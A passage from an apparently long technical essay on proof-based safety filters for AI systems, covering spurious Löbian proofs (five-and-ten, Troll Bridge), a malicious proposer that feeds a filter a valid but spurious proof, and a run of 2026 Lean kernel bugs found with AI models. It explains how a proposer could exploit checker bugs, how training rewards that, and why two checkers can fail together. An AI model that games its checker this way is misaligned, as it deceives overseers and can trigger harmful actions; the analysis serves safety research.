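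The checker accepts the proof and the controller adds 50 kg of chlorine. The axiom had been true every day until the controller acted on it. The theory can still be consistent if it doesn't describe the filter and proposer well enough to prove that they will add the chlorine.

The online post *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* explains that if a sound theory proves an action yields at least a certain utility, a machine that takes the action gets at least that utility. Likewise, if the theory proves that an action is safe if taken, a machine that takes it will be safe. A true conditional about an action can therefore mislead the machine only if it does not take that action, but this can still cause trouble when the machine compares actions.

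### The five-and-ten problem

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe an agent that can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible. It has an accurate description of its own program and of its surroundings, which pay out whatever it takes. Its rule is:

- Search for proofs of sentences of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10.
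- If the search finds one in which x is greater than y, take the $5.
- Otherwise, take the $10.

The search succeeds if it runs for long enough, although one would expect it to fail. Let P be the sentence "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing".

1. Suppose T proves P.
2. The search then finds a proof in which x is greater than y, so the agent takes the $5.
3. The agent gets $5, so the first half of P is true.
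4. The agent does not take the $10, so the second half is vacuously true.
5. So if T proves P, then P is true.
6. T can carry out this reasoning itself by examining the agent's program. By Löb's theorem, T therefore proves P.
7. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof, although every step is valid and P is true. T also has an ordinary proof that taking the $10 yields $10. This does not contradict P, because the two statements together imply only that the agent does not take the $10, which is correct. Thinking longer doesn't help the agent, because the proof contains no mistake to find.

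This agent's rule treats the $10 as a default. An agent without a default could look for any proof of what both actions yield and take the better one. Its choice then depends on the order of its search. If it tries short proofs first, it takes the $10, because the true payoffs are very easy to prove. But if working out what the $10 yields requires a long calculation, a spurious proof can be shorter than a proof of the true payoffs, because it can skip the calculation and use the fact that the agent does not take the $10.

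### A car that chooses the slow road

The parable *agency and the unreliable autonomous car* shows that a machine's choice can depend on the order in which it searches for proofs. A car can take a fast road and arrive at 1 pm, or a slow road and arrive at 2 pm. It lists all nine sentences that assign each road an arrival time of 1, 2 or 3 pm, and shuffles them. It then goes through the list, searching for a proof of each sentence that is at most a million characters long. Once it finds one, it takes the road with the earlier time in that sentence.

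The first sentence the car tries to prove happens to be "if I take the slow road, I arrive at 2 pm, and if I take the fast road, I arrive at 3 pm". A proof of this sentence would send the car down the slow road, where it would arrive at 2 pm, and the claim about the fast road would be vacuously true because the car wouldn't take it. By Löb's theorem such a proof exists, so the car takes the slow road and the passenger arrives an hour late. If the first sentence had given the true times for both roads, the car could have proved it from the map and taken the fast one.

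In the parable's first version, the car looked for a proof that each sentence was consistent with its model of the world. A reader, JBlack, objected that the car would search all nine sentences and never find one. A proof that the car's theory is consistent with a sentence would also prove that the theory itself is consistent, which Gödel's theorem rules out unless the theory is inconsistent. JBlack also pointed out that consistency is too weak a reason to accept a sentence, since a sentence and its negation can both be consistent with the same theory. The author changed the step so that the car looks for a proof of the sentence itself.

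JBlack's other objection was that Löb's theorem assumes proofs of unlimited length, while the car's search stops at a million characters. The author cited AI researcher Andrew Critch's version of the theorem for proofs of limited length, but had not studied it closely. That version needs extra assumptions, because a limited search may miss the proof that would mislead the car. The parable is a sound warning about this kind of algorithm, but it does not establish that a million characters would be enough to find that proof.

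### A proposer that supplies a spurious proof

A filter that compares actions the way the five-and-ten agent does is no longer safe with every proposer. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, which credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the problem, describes an agent that receives a proof from outside. If the proof is valid and shows that some action is best, the agent takes that action. A malicious proof searcher then gives the agent a proof that is valid but spurious.

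The pool controller could fall for the same attack. Suppose its fallback is to do nothing, which is worth 0, and that adding 50 kg of chlorine is worth −100. The filter allows an action if the proposer proves that it is worth at least as much as the fallback. The proposer is a program that looks for a proof of this sentence and submits it:

"If I add 50 kg, the result is −100, and if I take the fallback, the result is −1,000."

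If there is such a proof, the controller adds 50 kg and gets −100. It does not take the fallback, so the second half of the sentence is vacuously true. The sentence is therefore true if it is provable, and by Löb's theorem it is provable. The proposer submits the proof, the checker correctly accepts it, and the controller adds the chlorine. This argument requires no false axiom.

The designers can prevent the attack by writing the comparison so that it doesn't depend on which action the machine actually takes. In Fallenstein and Soares's suggester-verifier design, EU(o, a) is a function of the action, so the default's value comes from putting the default into the formula, whether or not the machine takes it. The Gödel machine compares two settings of its switchbit in a similar way. In the water tank, whether adding 500 litres is safe depends on the level and the amount, so a proof that the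 machine will not add 500 litres does not help the proposer.

Demski and Garrabrant point out that anyone who writes such a function has already divided the world into the agent and everything else, and they call that division "most of the work". It is easy to make when the machine controls a pump, but much harder when other machines run the same program or predict the machine's actions, or when the outcome depends on whether the machine's own reasoning is consistent.

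### Doing what one has proved one will not do

A simple repair for the five-and-ten agent is a rule called "playing chicken with the universe." The agent first looks for proofs that it will not take some action. If it finds one, it takes that action at once.

The rule works if T is sound. If T proved that the agent does not take the $10, the agent would take it, and T would have proved something false. So T has no such proof. T cannot have the spurious proof either, because "if I take the $10, I get nothing" and the ordinary proof that the $10 yields $10 would together imply that the agent does not take it. In a 2014 MIRI report, research associate Tsvi Benson-Tilsen found that, for a class of simple agents that know the order in which they search for proofs, playing chicken is the only way to guarantee the best choice.

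In a safety filter, however, the rule is dangerous. Designers would want a proof that the pool controller will never add 50 kg, but under this rule the proof would make the controller add 50 kg. This never happens if the theory is sound, but with the false axiom about 2 kg, or any contradiction in the theory, the rule would cause the overdose even if no proposer suggested it.

### Troll Bridge

Sam Eisenstat devised a problem, retold in Demski's online post *Troll Bridge*, that defeats even agents that avoid the five-and-ten mistake. An agent can reach its destination by crossing a bridge, for a payoff of 10, or by wading through a stream, for a payoff of 0. A troll will blow up the bridge, for a payoff of −10, if the agent crosses for a bad reason. In the first version, the reason is bad if the agent's theory, PA, is inconsistent. The agent takes the action for which it can prove the highest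 payoff, and by default it does not cross.

Let B be the sentence "if the agent crosses, the payoff is −10".

1. Suppose PA proves B, and suppose the agent crosses.
2. The agent crosses only if it has proved a better payoff for crossing, such as 10.
3. The payoff cannot be both −10 and 10, so PA proves that the agent does not cross.
4. PA can also retrace the search that led the agent to cross, so PA proves that the agent crosses. PA is therefore inconsistent.
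5. The troll blows up the bridge, and the payoff is −10.
6. So if PA proves B, then B is true.
7. By Löb's theorem, PA proves B.

The agent therefore stays off the bridge. A reader objected that Demski's version applies Löb's theorem inside the assumption that the agent crosses, a step that is not valid in general. The proof given here drops that assumption before applying the theorem, so the objection does not apply to it.

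Demski objects to the agent's certainty that the bridge would have blown up, when at most it should be unsure. He does not blame it for refusing to cross, because the bridge is safe only if PA is consistent, and the agent cannot prove that.

Eisenstat's original version, in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, is closer to an action filter. The agent takes action 1 only if it proves that action 1 yields 10, and otherwise takes action 2, which yields 5. Action 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't. PA proves that action 1 yields 0, so the agent takes action 2. Eisenstat calls the reasoning "causally backwards" because it infers from the action that the proof search must have succeeded, although the search causes the action.

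The pool controller is in a similar position when it considers a successor that is harmless if T is consistent and dangerous if it isn't. The Löbian obstacle prevents it from proving that the rewrite is safe. If its safety sentence is a conditional about its own action, T also proves that the rewrite would be dangerous. The controller keeps its old program in either case, but an engineer who read the proof of danger could easily think the successor was faulty.

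The same argument applies to Demski's second agent, which weighs probabilities. It gives probability 0 to anything its theory refutes, and its own chicken rule makes it cross if it gives crossing a probability of 0. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected payoff. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. Now suppose the theory proves B and the agent crosses anyway. Crossing had an expected payoff of −10 and wading had 0, so the agent must have crossed because of the chicken rule, and the bridge blows up. As before, B is true if it is provable, so it is provable.

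An agent that was 99% sure it would cross for a good reason should expect 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8 from crossing. This agent is certain that crossing would yield −10, and it would refuse to cross even if the explosion's payoff were only −0.000001. Demski says that an agent using logical induction could cross safely many times, earning 10 each time, and then stop when it finds the proof, though he leaves out the details of that case.

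An agent that keeps the chicken rule won't cross the bridge, but dropping the rule would bring back spurious proofs, which Demski considers much more common than trolls.

### Shorter searches and random actions

Eisenstat's example was a reply to Scott Garrabrant's suggestion that the length of proofs might separate real consequences of an action from spurious ones. Suppose Eisenstat's agent considers only proofs up to a length n. The proof that action 1 yields 0 is short, and its length grows only in proportion to the logarithm of n. One can also prove in PA that action 1 yields 10, by running the agent and showing that it doesn't take action 1. But that proof must be longer than n, since otherwise the agent would have found it and taken action 1. The more sensible conclusion therefore has the longer proof. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tried a different measure of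 length, and Eisenstat found a counterexample to that one too.

A reader of *Troll Bridge* proposed that the agent should stop reasoning before it reaches the spurious proof. Demski replied that the proof is short, so the agent would have to stop very early, when its other beliefs are still unreliable. A limit on proof length can only make a safety filter reject more, so it is harmless in that respect. But the attack on the pool's fallback remains possible if the spurious proof fits within the limit.

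Uncertainty about the hardware does not reliably help either. Demski and Garrabrant note that an agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still make the usual mistake within that 95%. They also imagine an agent that always takes the left path. It reasons that it would take the right path only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, in which case it would be insane and other things would go badly too. This gives the agent a well-defined but useless estimate of what would happen if it took the right path.

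The agent could instead occasionally take each action at random and learn from the results, as long as it cannot predict when it will do so. This often works, but an action taken once by surprise can have different results from the same action taken habitually. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of a candidate for a security guard job whose interviewer can read the candidate's source code. A single random theft might go unpunished, but a candidate with a policy of stealing would not get the job. In Troll Bridge, the troll can count random crossing as a bad reason and blow up the bridge. A more basic problem for a safety filter is that random actions happen without a proof of safety.

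### Asking what an action would cause

The remaining repair is to stop treating "what would happen if I did this" as a question about what is provable. Eisenstat compares this approach to causal diagrams, where one can imagine changing a variable while cutting its links to its usual causes. An agent that imagined crossing in this way would change its action and its effects, but would infer nothing about why it crossed. In Troll Bridge, that would block the step from "the agent crosses" to "PA is inconsistent". Eisenstat adds that nobody yet has a good way to do this for logical statements, where no diagram marks which facts are causes.

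In the discussion below *Troll Bridge*, Demski favoured having an agent learn from experience what to expect from its actions. An agent that has crossed many similar bridges safely would expect to cross the next one safely, even if it could prove otherwise. A reader worried that such an agent would be ignoring conclusive evidence from its own logic. Demski accepted this conflict with logic because any agent whose expectations always follow what is provable will fail at the bridge.

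That may be a reasonable tradeoff for an agent whose goal is high payoffs. A proof-based filter that made the same tradeoff would allow an action because similar actions had gone well, instead of requiring a proof. The function used in the suggester-verifier design keeps the proof requirement, but only where the designers can say what each action would do without referring to the machine's own reasoning.

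### Whether refusing to cross is a mistake

Some readers thought the agent was right. One argued roughly that if the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, so it must have proved that it is consistent, which means it is inconsistent and the bridge will blow up. Another reader thought this reasoning was correct for an onlooker who sees the agent step onto the bridge, but wrong for the agent while it is still deciding.

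Demski answered with an example from chess. A player can force checkmate in four moves by putting the queen in danger, but reasons that only poor players endanger their queens, that a poor player would bungle the checkmate, and that the move is therefore bad. Pressed on this, Demski conceded that a move that looks foolish can be fair evidence that one's next moves will be foolish too. He still rejected the circular case, in which the only reason to think the move foolish is that one would play badly after making it. He was willing to believe that the purely logical agent avoids this circularity, because it has an independent reason not to cross, which is that it cannot prove crossing is safe. The probabilistic agent lacks that reason, because it could cross as a calculated risk.

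A safety filter resembles the logical agent. It is designed to reject actions it cannot prove safe, including those whose safety depends on the filter's own consistency. The designers might well accept these refusals, unless the fallback is bad. If the pool controller's current program has a slow leak in its chlorine valve routine, and every replacement is safe only if T is consistent, the controller will keep running the faulty program.

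## When a proof checker accepts a false proof

A proof checker is a program, so it can have bugs. If a bug lets it accept a proof of a contradiction, the filter will approve every action, just as it would with contradictory axioms, even if the theory itself is sound. In the summer of 2026, people working with AI models found several such bugs in Lean, the language the travel agent must use for its proofs.

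### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant is a program for writing proofs that a computer can check. Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq) are two of the best known. The user enters a statement and works with the system to build a proof term, a complete formal proof of that statement. A small program called the kernel then checks whether the term proves the statement.

Lean treats statements as types, the programmer's term for kinds of data such as "number" or "text". A proof is a piece of data whose type is the statement it proves. For example, a proof of "if P then Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. Lean therefore checks a proof by checking that every function gets the type of input it expects, as many programming languages do before they run a program.

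Suppose the water tank contains 60 litres and its theory has the axiom "for every n, if 60 + n is at most 100, then Safe(add n)". In Lean this axiom acts as a function that takes a number n and a proof that 60 + n is at most 100. Given 30 and a proof that 60 + 30 is at most 100, it returns a proof of Safe(add 30). If it is applied to 500 and the same proof, the kernel rejects the term because the second input has the wrong type. It would have to be a proof that 60 + 500 is at most 100. A kernel that skipped this one check would accept the term as a proof of Safe(add 500).

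People rarely write proof terms by hand. They use tactics, which are programs that search for a proof or fill in routine steps. According to Lean's language reference, the kernel checks every term a tactic produces, so a bug in a tactic does not threaten soundness and at worst yields a term that the kernel rejects. Because soundness depends on the kernel, designers try to keep it small.

Even a small kernel has complicated work to do. It has to recognise that "60 + 30" and "90" are the same number, and doing the same for long expressions can be hard. It also has to process new data types. When a user defines a tree as a label together with a list of smaller trees, the kernel produces a rule for proving things about all such trees by induction. It first rewrites the definition into simpler auxiliary ones, and it must not lose anything that needs checking.

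### Why a kernel bug has the effect of a contradiction

Lean has a statement called False, which has no proof. It also has a valid proof of "if False, then S" for every statement S, which is the rule of explosion. If a bug lets the kernel accept a term as a proof of False, anyone can apply the proof of "if False, then Safe(add 500)" to that term, and the kernel will accept the result as a proof of Safe(add 500).

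In practice, the filter's theory is the set of statements for which the kernel will accept some term, whatever the logic on paper says. After a bug of this kind, that set contains every statement. For example, the travel agent could "prove" that sending the passport to an outside address respects the contract, and the Airlock would execute the call.

The remedies for contradictory axioms do not help much here. The premises are consistent, so testing them for consistency reveals no problem. A logic without explosion doesn't help either if the bug gives a direct proof of Safe(add 500), as the skipped check does. But a kernel bug is easier to repair than a bad axiom. The programmers fix the code, proofs that don't depend on the bug remain valid, and a separately written checker may reject the false proof even before the fix.

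### A spike in bugs in 2026

Such bugs used to be rare. *Lean4Lean* (2024) mentions "periodic news of unsoundnesses in Rocq", where many features interact inside the kernel, and explains that Lean's designers chose a simpler kernel partly for this reason. Nobody reported a soundness bug in Lean 3's kernel during its release history. The current version, Lean 4, also did well for years. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Lean developer Joachim Breitner recalls very few soundness bugs before 2026. Then AI models became very good at finding them, and he describes a short spike of them in Lean's kernel, other Lean checkers and other proof assistants.

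Breitner explains that Lean's developers recommend checking proofs with several independent programs as well as the kernel, in the hope that a bug in one will be missing from the others. One of these programs is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in the programming language Rust.

Seven bugs in Rocq is a striking number for a system that mathematicians and engineers have relied on for decades. The experiment shows what a model can do when an informed person asks it to look for bugs, not what it would do if simply asked for a proof. One model's failure to find bugs in Lean's kernel was weak evidence that the kernel had none. Four months later, a person using a newer model found one.

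### A bug that needs code inside the checker

Patrick Hulin found a bug in Lean's kernel with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an AI model from OpenAI. The kernel skipped a check on one kind of definition, so a malicious program could get a proof of False accepted. Lean (2026) released version 4.32.1 on 22 July to fix the bug.

A Lean file can contain programs as well as proofs, and Lean runs the programs while it processes the file. Mathematicians use this to invent notation and write their own tactics. But a hostile program running in the same process as the kernel already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted than exploiting the missing check, so Lean's developers said that the bug opened no new line of attack.

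They recommend a tool called comparator for proofs from untrusted sources. It runs the untrusted file in a sandbox, a closed-off environment, and exports only the finished definitions and proof terms, which contain no code that could run. Comparator then compares the exported statement with a trusted copy and has the kernel check the proof. Hulin's bug does not affect this procedure.

Comparing the statements matters too. In the online discussion *A better Lean checker*, Rute (2025) gave the example of a file that changes the plus sign to mean multiplication and then proves "1 + 0 = 0". The kernel is right to accept the proof, because 1 times 0 is 0, but a reader would think the statement was about addition.

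### The Collatz "disproof"

Three days after the release of 4.32.1, Ramana Kumar, who had worked on self-trusting agents in Botworld, published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced in Lean with AI assistance. The conjecture concerns a procedure that halves a number if it is even, and multiplies it by three and adds one if it is odd. Starting from 6, repeating this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1, and mathematicians have tried to prove it for almost a century.

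The proof contained no "sorry", the word that marks a gap in a Lean proof, and Lean's kernel accepted it. According to the Lean developers' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the proof exploited a bug in how the kernel handled nested definitions, such as a tree that contains a list of trees. The kernel dropped some parts of such a definition when it built its auxiliary version, so it never checked them. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's long proof to a short proof of False and reported it. The developers proposed a fix within an hour, and version 4.32.2 came out the same day.

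Lean's standard front end, which translates what users type, catches the malformed definition, so an attacker has to bypass it and send the definition straight to the kernel. The developers describe the bug as a mistake in the implementation, not a flaw in Lean's logic. Even so, a filter that relies on the kernel can accept a false proof until someone installs the fix.

Unlike Hulin's bug, this one could also be exploited through comparator, as Lean's notes for 4.32.2 confirm. The bad definition is ordinary data, so the export preserves it, and the kernel that reads the export has the same bug. Another checker, lean4lean, was also affected because its author had carried over the official kernel's treatment of these definitions.

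Nanoda did check the part that the official kernel skipped, but a week-old version of nanoda still accepted Kumar's proof. That version had an unrelated bug, which made it fail to verify a name elsewhere in the proof. The proof got past both checkers by placing an expression that nanoda wrongly accepted in the part that the official kernel skipped. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and a fix was available about a week before Gopinathan's report, so an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected the proof.

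It is unclear how the proof came to use both bugs. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. Breitner suggested that both bugs surfaced at about the same time because models had recently become strong enough to find them. Either explanation weakens the case for a filter that relies on two checkers, since the proposer may be able to find bugs in both or read about them. Two checkers are still harder to fool than one, because an attacker needs a bug in each.

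*Why is it all in the kernel?*, a Machine Logic blog post about the Collatz case, reports that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants too. Lean's record of soundness bugs in 2026 partly reflects how many people were looking for them.

### Eight fixes in a month

The Collatz case led Lean's developers to examine the kernel more closely. The notes for Lean 4.33.0, from 10 August, list five soundness bugs, including the two from July. Only two of the five affected people who used comparator.

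Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then reported three more ways to prove False, which he had found with the company's internal models. Lean 4.33.1, released on 21 August, fixed them. This brought the total to eight soundness fixes in a month, six of them in the kernel.

The first of Selsam's bugs was in how the kernel stored equalities. The kernel's equality test never accepts unequal expressions as equal, but it sometimes fails to recognise equal ones. The kernel also combined earlier results, so if it had found that A equals B and B equals C, it treated A and C as equal, even where a direct test would have failed. This inference was mathematically correct, but it made the kernel's results depend on the order of the tests. Other parts of the kernel relied on getting the same result every time, and an OpenAI agent used the inconsistency to build two different proofs of False.

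Because of the second bug, the kernel sometimes returned "no" when it should have rejected an expression as meaningless, and so skipped a later check. Nanoda had the same bug and also accepted the resulting false proof. Kumar's proof, by contrast, had needed a different bug in each checker.

The third was in Lean's runtime, the software that manages memory for Lean programs, so a mathematician could have read every rule in the kernel and found nothing wrong. The runtime counts the references to each object to determine when to free its memory. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, a specially built proof could push a counter past its maximum, corrupt the memory and lead the kernel to accept False.

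### A disagreement between two ways of computing

*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in September 2026, described a bug outside the kernel. Lean marked the company's "proof" as checked, although it was short enough for a screenshot and mathematicians had taken more than 350 years to prove the theorem.

Lean can evaluate an expression by following its logical definition or, much faster, by compiling it into machine code and running it. The two methods should always agree, but Trail of Bits found a function on text for which they gave different answers when the input was extremely large. A proof could then show that the same piece of text was both empty and not empty, and any statement can be proved from a contradiction.

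This works only if the proof asks Lean to trust the result of compiled code. Lean records that trust as an extra axiom, so anyone who lists the axioms behind the "proof" of Fermat's theorem can see it. A filter that permits only standard axioms would reject the proof. Lean's developers merged a repair for the memory problem about three hours after the report, and another contributor removed the remaining disagreement five days after the report. Lean's notes for version 4.34.0, from 14 September, list both fixes.

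The table shows how the main bugs differ in what they can get past.

| Fix released | Found by | Could fool | Could not fool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.32.1, 22 July | Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | Official kernel, with hostile code in the same process | Comparator |
| 4.32.2, 28 July | Kumar, with AI assistance | Official kernel, comparator, lean4lean | Up-to-date nanoda |
| 4.33.1, 21 August (equalities) | Selsam, with OpenAI's models | Official kernel | Nanoda |
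| 4.33.1, 21 August (skipped check) | Selsam, with OpenAI's models | Official kernel, nanoda | Probably lean4lean |
| 4.33.1, 21 August (memory counter) | Selsam, with OpenAI's models | Official kernel, with 18 GB of free memory | Checkers that do not use Lean's runtime |
| 4.34.0, 14 September | Trail of Bits, with GPT-5.6 | Proofs that trust compiled code | A filter that permits only standard axioms |

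### What a proposer gains from a bug

Lean's developers point out that Selsam's three bugs require deliberately constructed input. They matter to someone who checks proofs from an untrusted source, but not to a mathematician who checks only her own work. The bugs always matter for a proof-based filter, because its purpose is to make an untrusted proposer safe to use.

Training against the filter may also reward the proposer for finding bugs. Suppose the pool controller's designers train a proposer on 1,000 possible actions and give it one point for each accepted proof. It can find valid safety proofs for 600 of the actions. Another 300 are safe, but their proofs are too hard for it to find, and the remaining 100 are dangerous. A proposer that submits only valid proofs scores 600. A proposer with an accepted proof of False scores 1,000, and it has to find that proof only once, because adding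 one step turns it into a proof of any safety sentence. The training process can't distinguish the extra 400 points from those earned with valid proofs, so it strengthens the behaviour that earned them.

A contradiction in the axioms would give the proposer the same opportunity, but designers can at least read their axioms and try to choose modest ones. A kernel has thousands of lines of code, and its correctness can also depend on a compiler, a memory manager and an arithmetic library. Lean's August release required a newer version of its arithmetic library because bugs in older versions could produce unsound results in rare cases.

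A proposer will not necessarily learn to cheat. The 2026 exploits required precise, unusual input, and a proof that almost exploits a bug earns no points, so a proposer working by trial and error can't tell when it is close. A proposer also has little to gain from cheating if its tasks are easy. However, a large language model may not have to rely on trial and error. It may have read release notes and bug reports in training, and it may be able to read the checker's source code. A machine whose checker is even a month out of date is then exposed to publicly documented bugs.

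A quick repair also protects a mathematician better than it protects a machine. When Gopinathan reported the Collatz bug, the developers could repair the kernel and everyone could run the proof again. A machine whose filter had accepted a false proof between Kumar's publication and the fix would already have acted on it. If it had rewritten itself, it might no longer have the checker that the fix was meant for.

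### Models that look for bugs on request

There is good evidence that AI models can find ways to fool a proof checker, but much weaker evidence that they do so without being asked.

Trail of Bits found its bug while testing a new way to review code with GPT-5.6. Lean's developers say Selsam's three bugs came from "AI adversarial testing", which means that people used models to attack the system. Hulin and Kumar also worked with models and then published the results.

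On 3 December 2026, Breitner called the worry about sneaky agents theoretical. He had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without explicit instructions, only "publicity stunts" in which someone made it look that way. But Rute's 2025 discussion mentions a "DeepSeek case", named after the Chinese AI company, as a very subtle example of how Lean had been tricked. That may be a case of an AI exploiting a bug without being told to, but the description is too brief to be strong evidence.

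It is also hard to tell whether a model deceived the checker deliberately. A model in training may produce a strange proof that the checker accepts, and be rewarded for it, without representing the proof as a cheat. In the logs, this looks much the same as deliberate deception. Only the AI companies have those logs, and they have not published a count of the false proofs their models found during ordinary training.

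### A bet on whether experts would notice

After the Collatz case, two specialists in formal verification, Max and Thomas, made a public bet of $256 for charity. Max wins if, within a year, someone publishes an AI-generated Lean proof of a claimed significant result that passes comparator and takes at least 48 hours to expose as flawed. At least two experienced Lean programmers must have spent time examining and discussing it. The flaw can be a bug in Lean or a subtle mistake in how the proof's author stated the result.

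They both expect more soundness bugs in Lean and expect some AI model to exploit one, but they disagree about whether experts would be fooled for two days.

Max, who works in formal methods and computer security, argues that AI companies have strong financial reasons to train models on theorem proving, because a computer can grade the answers, and that such training consistently produces models that cheat. He says some of the bugs OpenAI reported may have turned up this way rather than in a deliberate search. He adds that security is never complete. For example, the Rowhammer attack changes data in memory by exploiting the physics of the chip, which no proof about the software would rule out. He also doubts that people can reliably spot a well-hidden trick by reading code.

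Thomas, who writes and reviews Lean programs for a living, thinks exploits are fragile and that a false proof which gets past the kernel will look wrong when examined another way. For example, if someone writes the Collatz proof's bad definition back out as ordinary Lean code, the front end rejects it at once. Code that tampers with Lean has to use a limited number of distinctive commands, which reviewers can search for. Once comparator has exported a proof, experts can examine it with any tool, and the proof cannot run code to interfere.

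The Collatz case supports Thomas, since people who examined the proof soon found the trick. Max replies that the trick was easy to find. He says Kumar used it playfully to launch a company whose product relies on a verified checker, and that even Anthropic's AI model Claude could spot the cheating. Thomas concedes that a small exploit would be much harder to find inside an enormous proof.

Enormous proofs already exist. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture closely connected with prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, and it is about 17 million lines of Lean. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that no human can read that much, so confidence in the result depends on the checker. On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities declared the proof correct in *Lean verification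 of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), having used several independent checkers, including two that come with proofs of their own correctness.

A win for Max would not settle whether models cheat unasked, because the bet's terms also cover a person who tells a model to produce a false proof. A win for Thomas would reassure a filter's designers only a little, because his case relies on experts who have two days and a reason to be suspicious, whereas a pool controller may check hundreds of proofs a day and act on each within seconds. The designers could automate some of his tests, such as writing every definition back out as ordinary code. But if the proposer earns points only for proofs that also pass those tests, it has an incentive to get around them.

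## How a proof checker can itself be verified

A filter's checker must be correct before anyone finds a way to get an invalid proof past it. Designers can shrink the code that decides what counts as proved, run every proof through several checkers, or prove that the checker's code is correct. Each method removes part of the trusted base, but not all of it.

### A small kernel

One method goes back to LCF, a proof assistant that Robin Milner and his colleagues built in the 1970s. HOL Light, a modern prover with the same design, has a kernel of only about 500 lines. It proves theorems in higher-order logic (HOL), which Fallenstein and Kumar used for their self-trusting prover.

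*OpenTheory* (Hurd, 2009) describes how such a kernel works. The program has a data type for theorems, and only the kernel can create values of that type. To create a theorem, all other code has to call one of the kernel's eleven functions, each of which applies one basic rule of inference. For example, one function takes an expression t and returns the theorem "t = t".

Suppose a search program tries to prove that it is safe to add 500 litres to the water tank, which already holds 60 of its 100 litres. The program can get a theorem only by calling the kernel. If the kernel is correct and the axioms are true, no series of calls returns Safe(add 500), even if the search program is enormous, badly written or malicious. The small kernel therefore removes all the search code from the trusted base.

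The kernel stays in the trusted base, and so does the programming language, because the language's type system stops code outside the kernel from creating theorems. If a compiler bug lets a program write anywhere in memory, hostile code can forge a theorem. Mulligan (2023) describes a kernel called Supervisionary that protects itself the way an operating system does, by running at a higher privilege level than the search code, which can reach it only through a limited set of calls. The designers have to trust the privilege mechanism instead of the type system.

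### Stored proofs and separate checkers

The slides *HOL Light* contrast this design with one named after the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn, in which the prover writes out a complete proof and a separate, simpler program checks it. Lean works this way, so programs such as nanoda can recheck its proofs. If the filter acts only when every checker accepts a proof, a false proof gets through only if all of them wrongly accept it. The designers still have to trust the logic that all the checkers implement, the file format for proofs, and the program that confirms the proof is about the right statement.

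HOL provers often keep no record of a proof once the kernel has returned the theorem. But Hurd points out that every proof method in such a prover ultimately calls the basic rules of its small kernel. The prover can therefore record those calls and pass them to another prover, which can check the proof independently.

The Lean Kernel Arena is a public test of Lean checkers. In late November 2026 it tested 36 entries, written in languages including Rust, Haskell, COBOL and the typesetting language TeX, on 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. Twenty-seven entries accepted none of the invalid proofs. Extra checking can also take little processor time. Checking Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, took the official checker about 34 minutes of processor time and the fastest entry about one minute.

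The 36 entries would give a filter fewer than 36 independent checks, because several are variants of one another, such as the same checker compiled for a different platform. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"* describes an experimental checker that its author made by modifying nanoda's code. That checker could have inherited any bug nanoda had at the time. The tests also cover only mistakes that somebody has already thought of, so the official kernel could still have undiscovered bugs even though it now rejects all 97 invalid proofs.

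### Two checkers and one proof in a million

Suppose each of two checkers wrongly accepts one bad proof in 1,000. Out of a million bad proofs, the first accepts 1,000. If the second checker's mistakes are unrelated to the first's, it accepts one in 1,000 of those, so a single bad proof gets past both. The general formula is

P(both accept) = P(first accepts) × P(second accepts, given that the first did)

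and the answer is one in a million only if the last factor is still one in 1,000.

That factor can be much larger even if the two programmers work independently, because both may make mistakes in the same difficult places. Suppose 10,000 of the million bad proofs use nested data types, which are hard to check. Each checker accepts one in ten of these and none of the others, so each still accepts 1,000 bad proofs. But one in 100 of the hard proofs now gets past both checkers, which is 100 proofs instead of one.

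In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities, working separately but from the same specification, wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs. Six versions never failed, and even the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs. However, two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those inputs eight versions failed. If the failures had been independent, the versions' individual failure rates would have led to only about 130 joint failures. Knight and Leveson concluded that some parts of the problem were harder than others, so different programmers went wrong on the same inputs.

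Lean's proof checkers have also failed together, though there is no reason to expect the same tenfold excess as in the students' radar programs, which are a different kind of software. In August 2026, the official kernel, written in C++, and nanoda, written in Rust, accepted the same false proof because both had the same bug. In the Arena's November results, six entries accepted the same invalid proof about nested types. The six include two pairs of variants, so four families of checkers shared the failure.

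Using AI models to write checkers may add another source of shared mistakes. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"*, an AI agent using Claude Code wrote all of one entry. Its description calls the checker "sound-by-construction on what it accepts", but the checker accepted two of the invalid proofs. If one model wrote several checkers, it might get the same rule wrong in each, though nobody seems to have measured how often this happens.

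### A proposer that aims at both checkers

The calculation so far covered bad proofs that turn up by chance. A proposer trying to get a bad proof accepted doesn't sample proofs at random. If both checkers wrongly accept one proof in a million, the proposer needs to find only that one, and can then adapt it to every action it wants approved.

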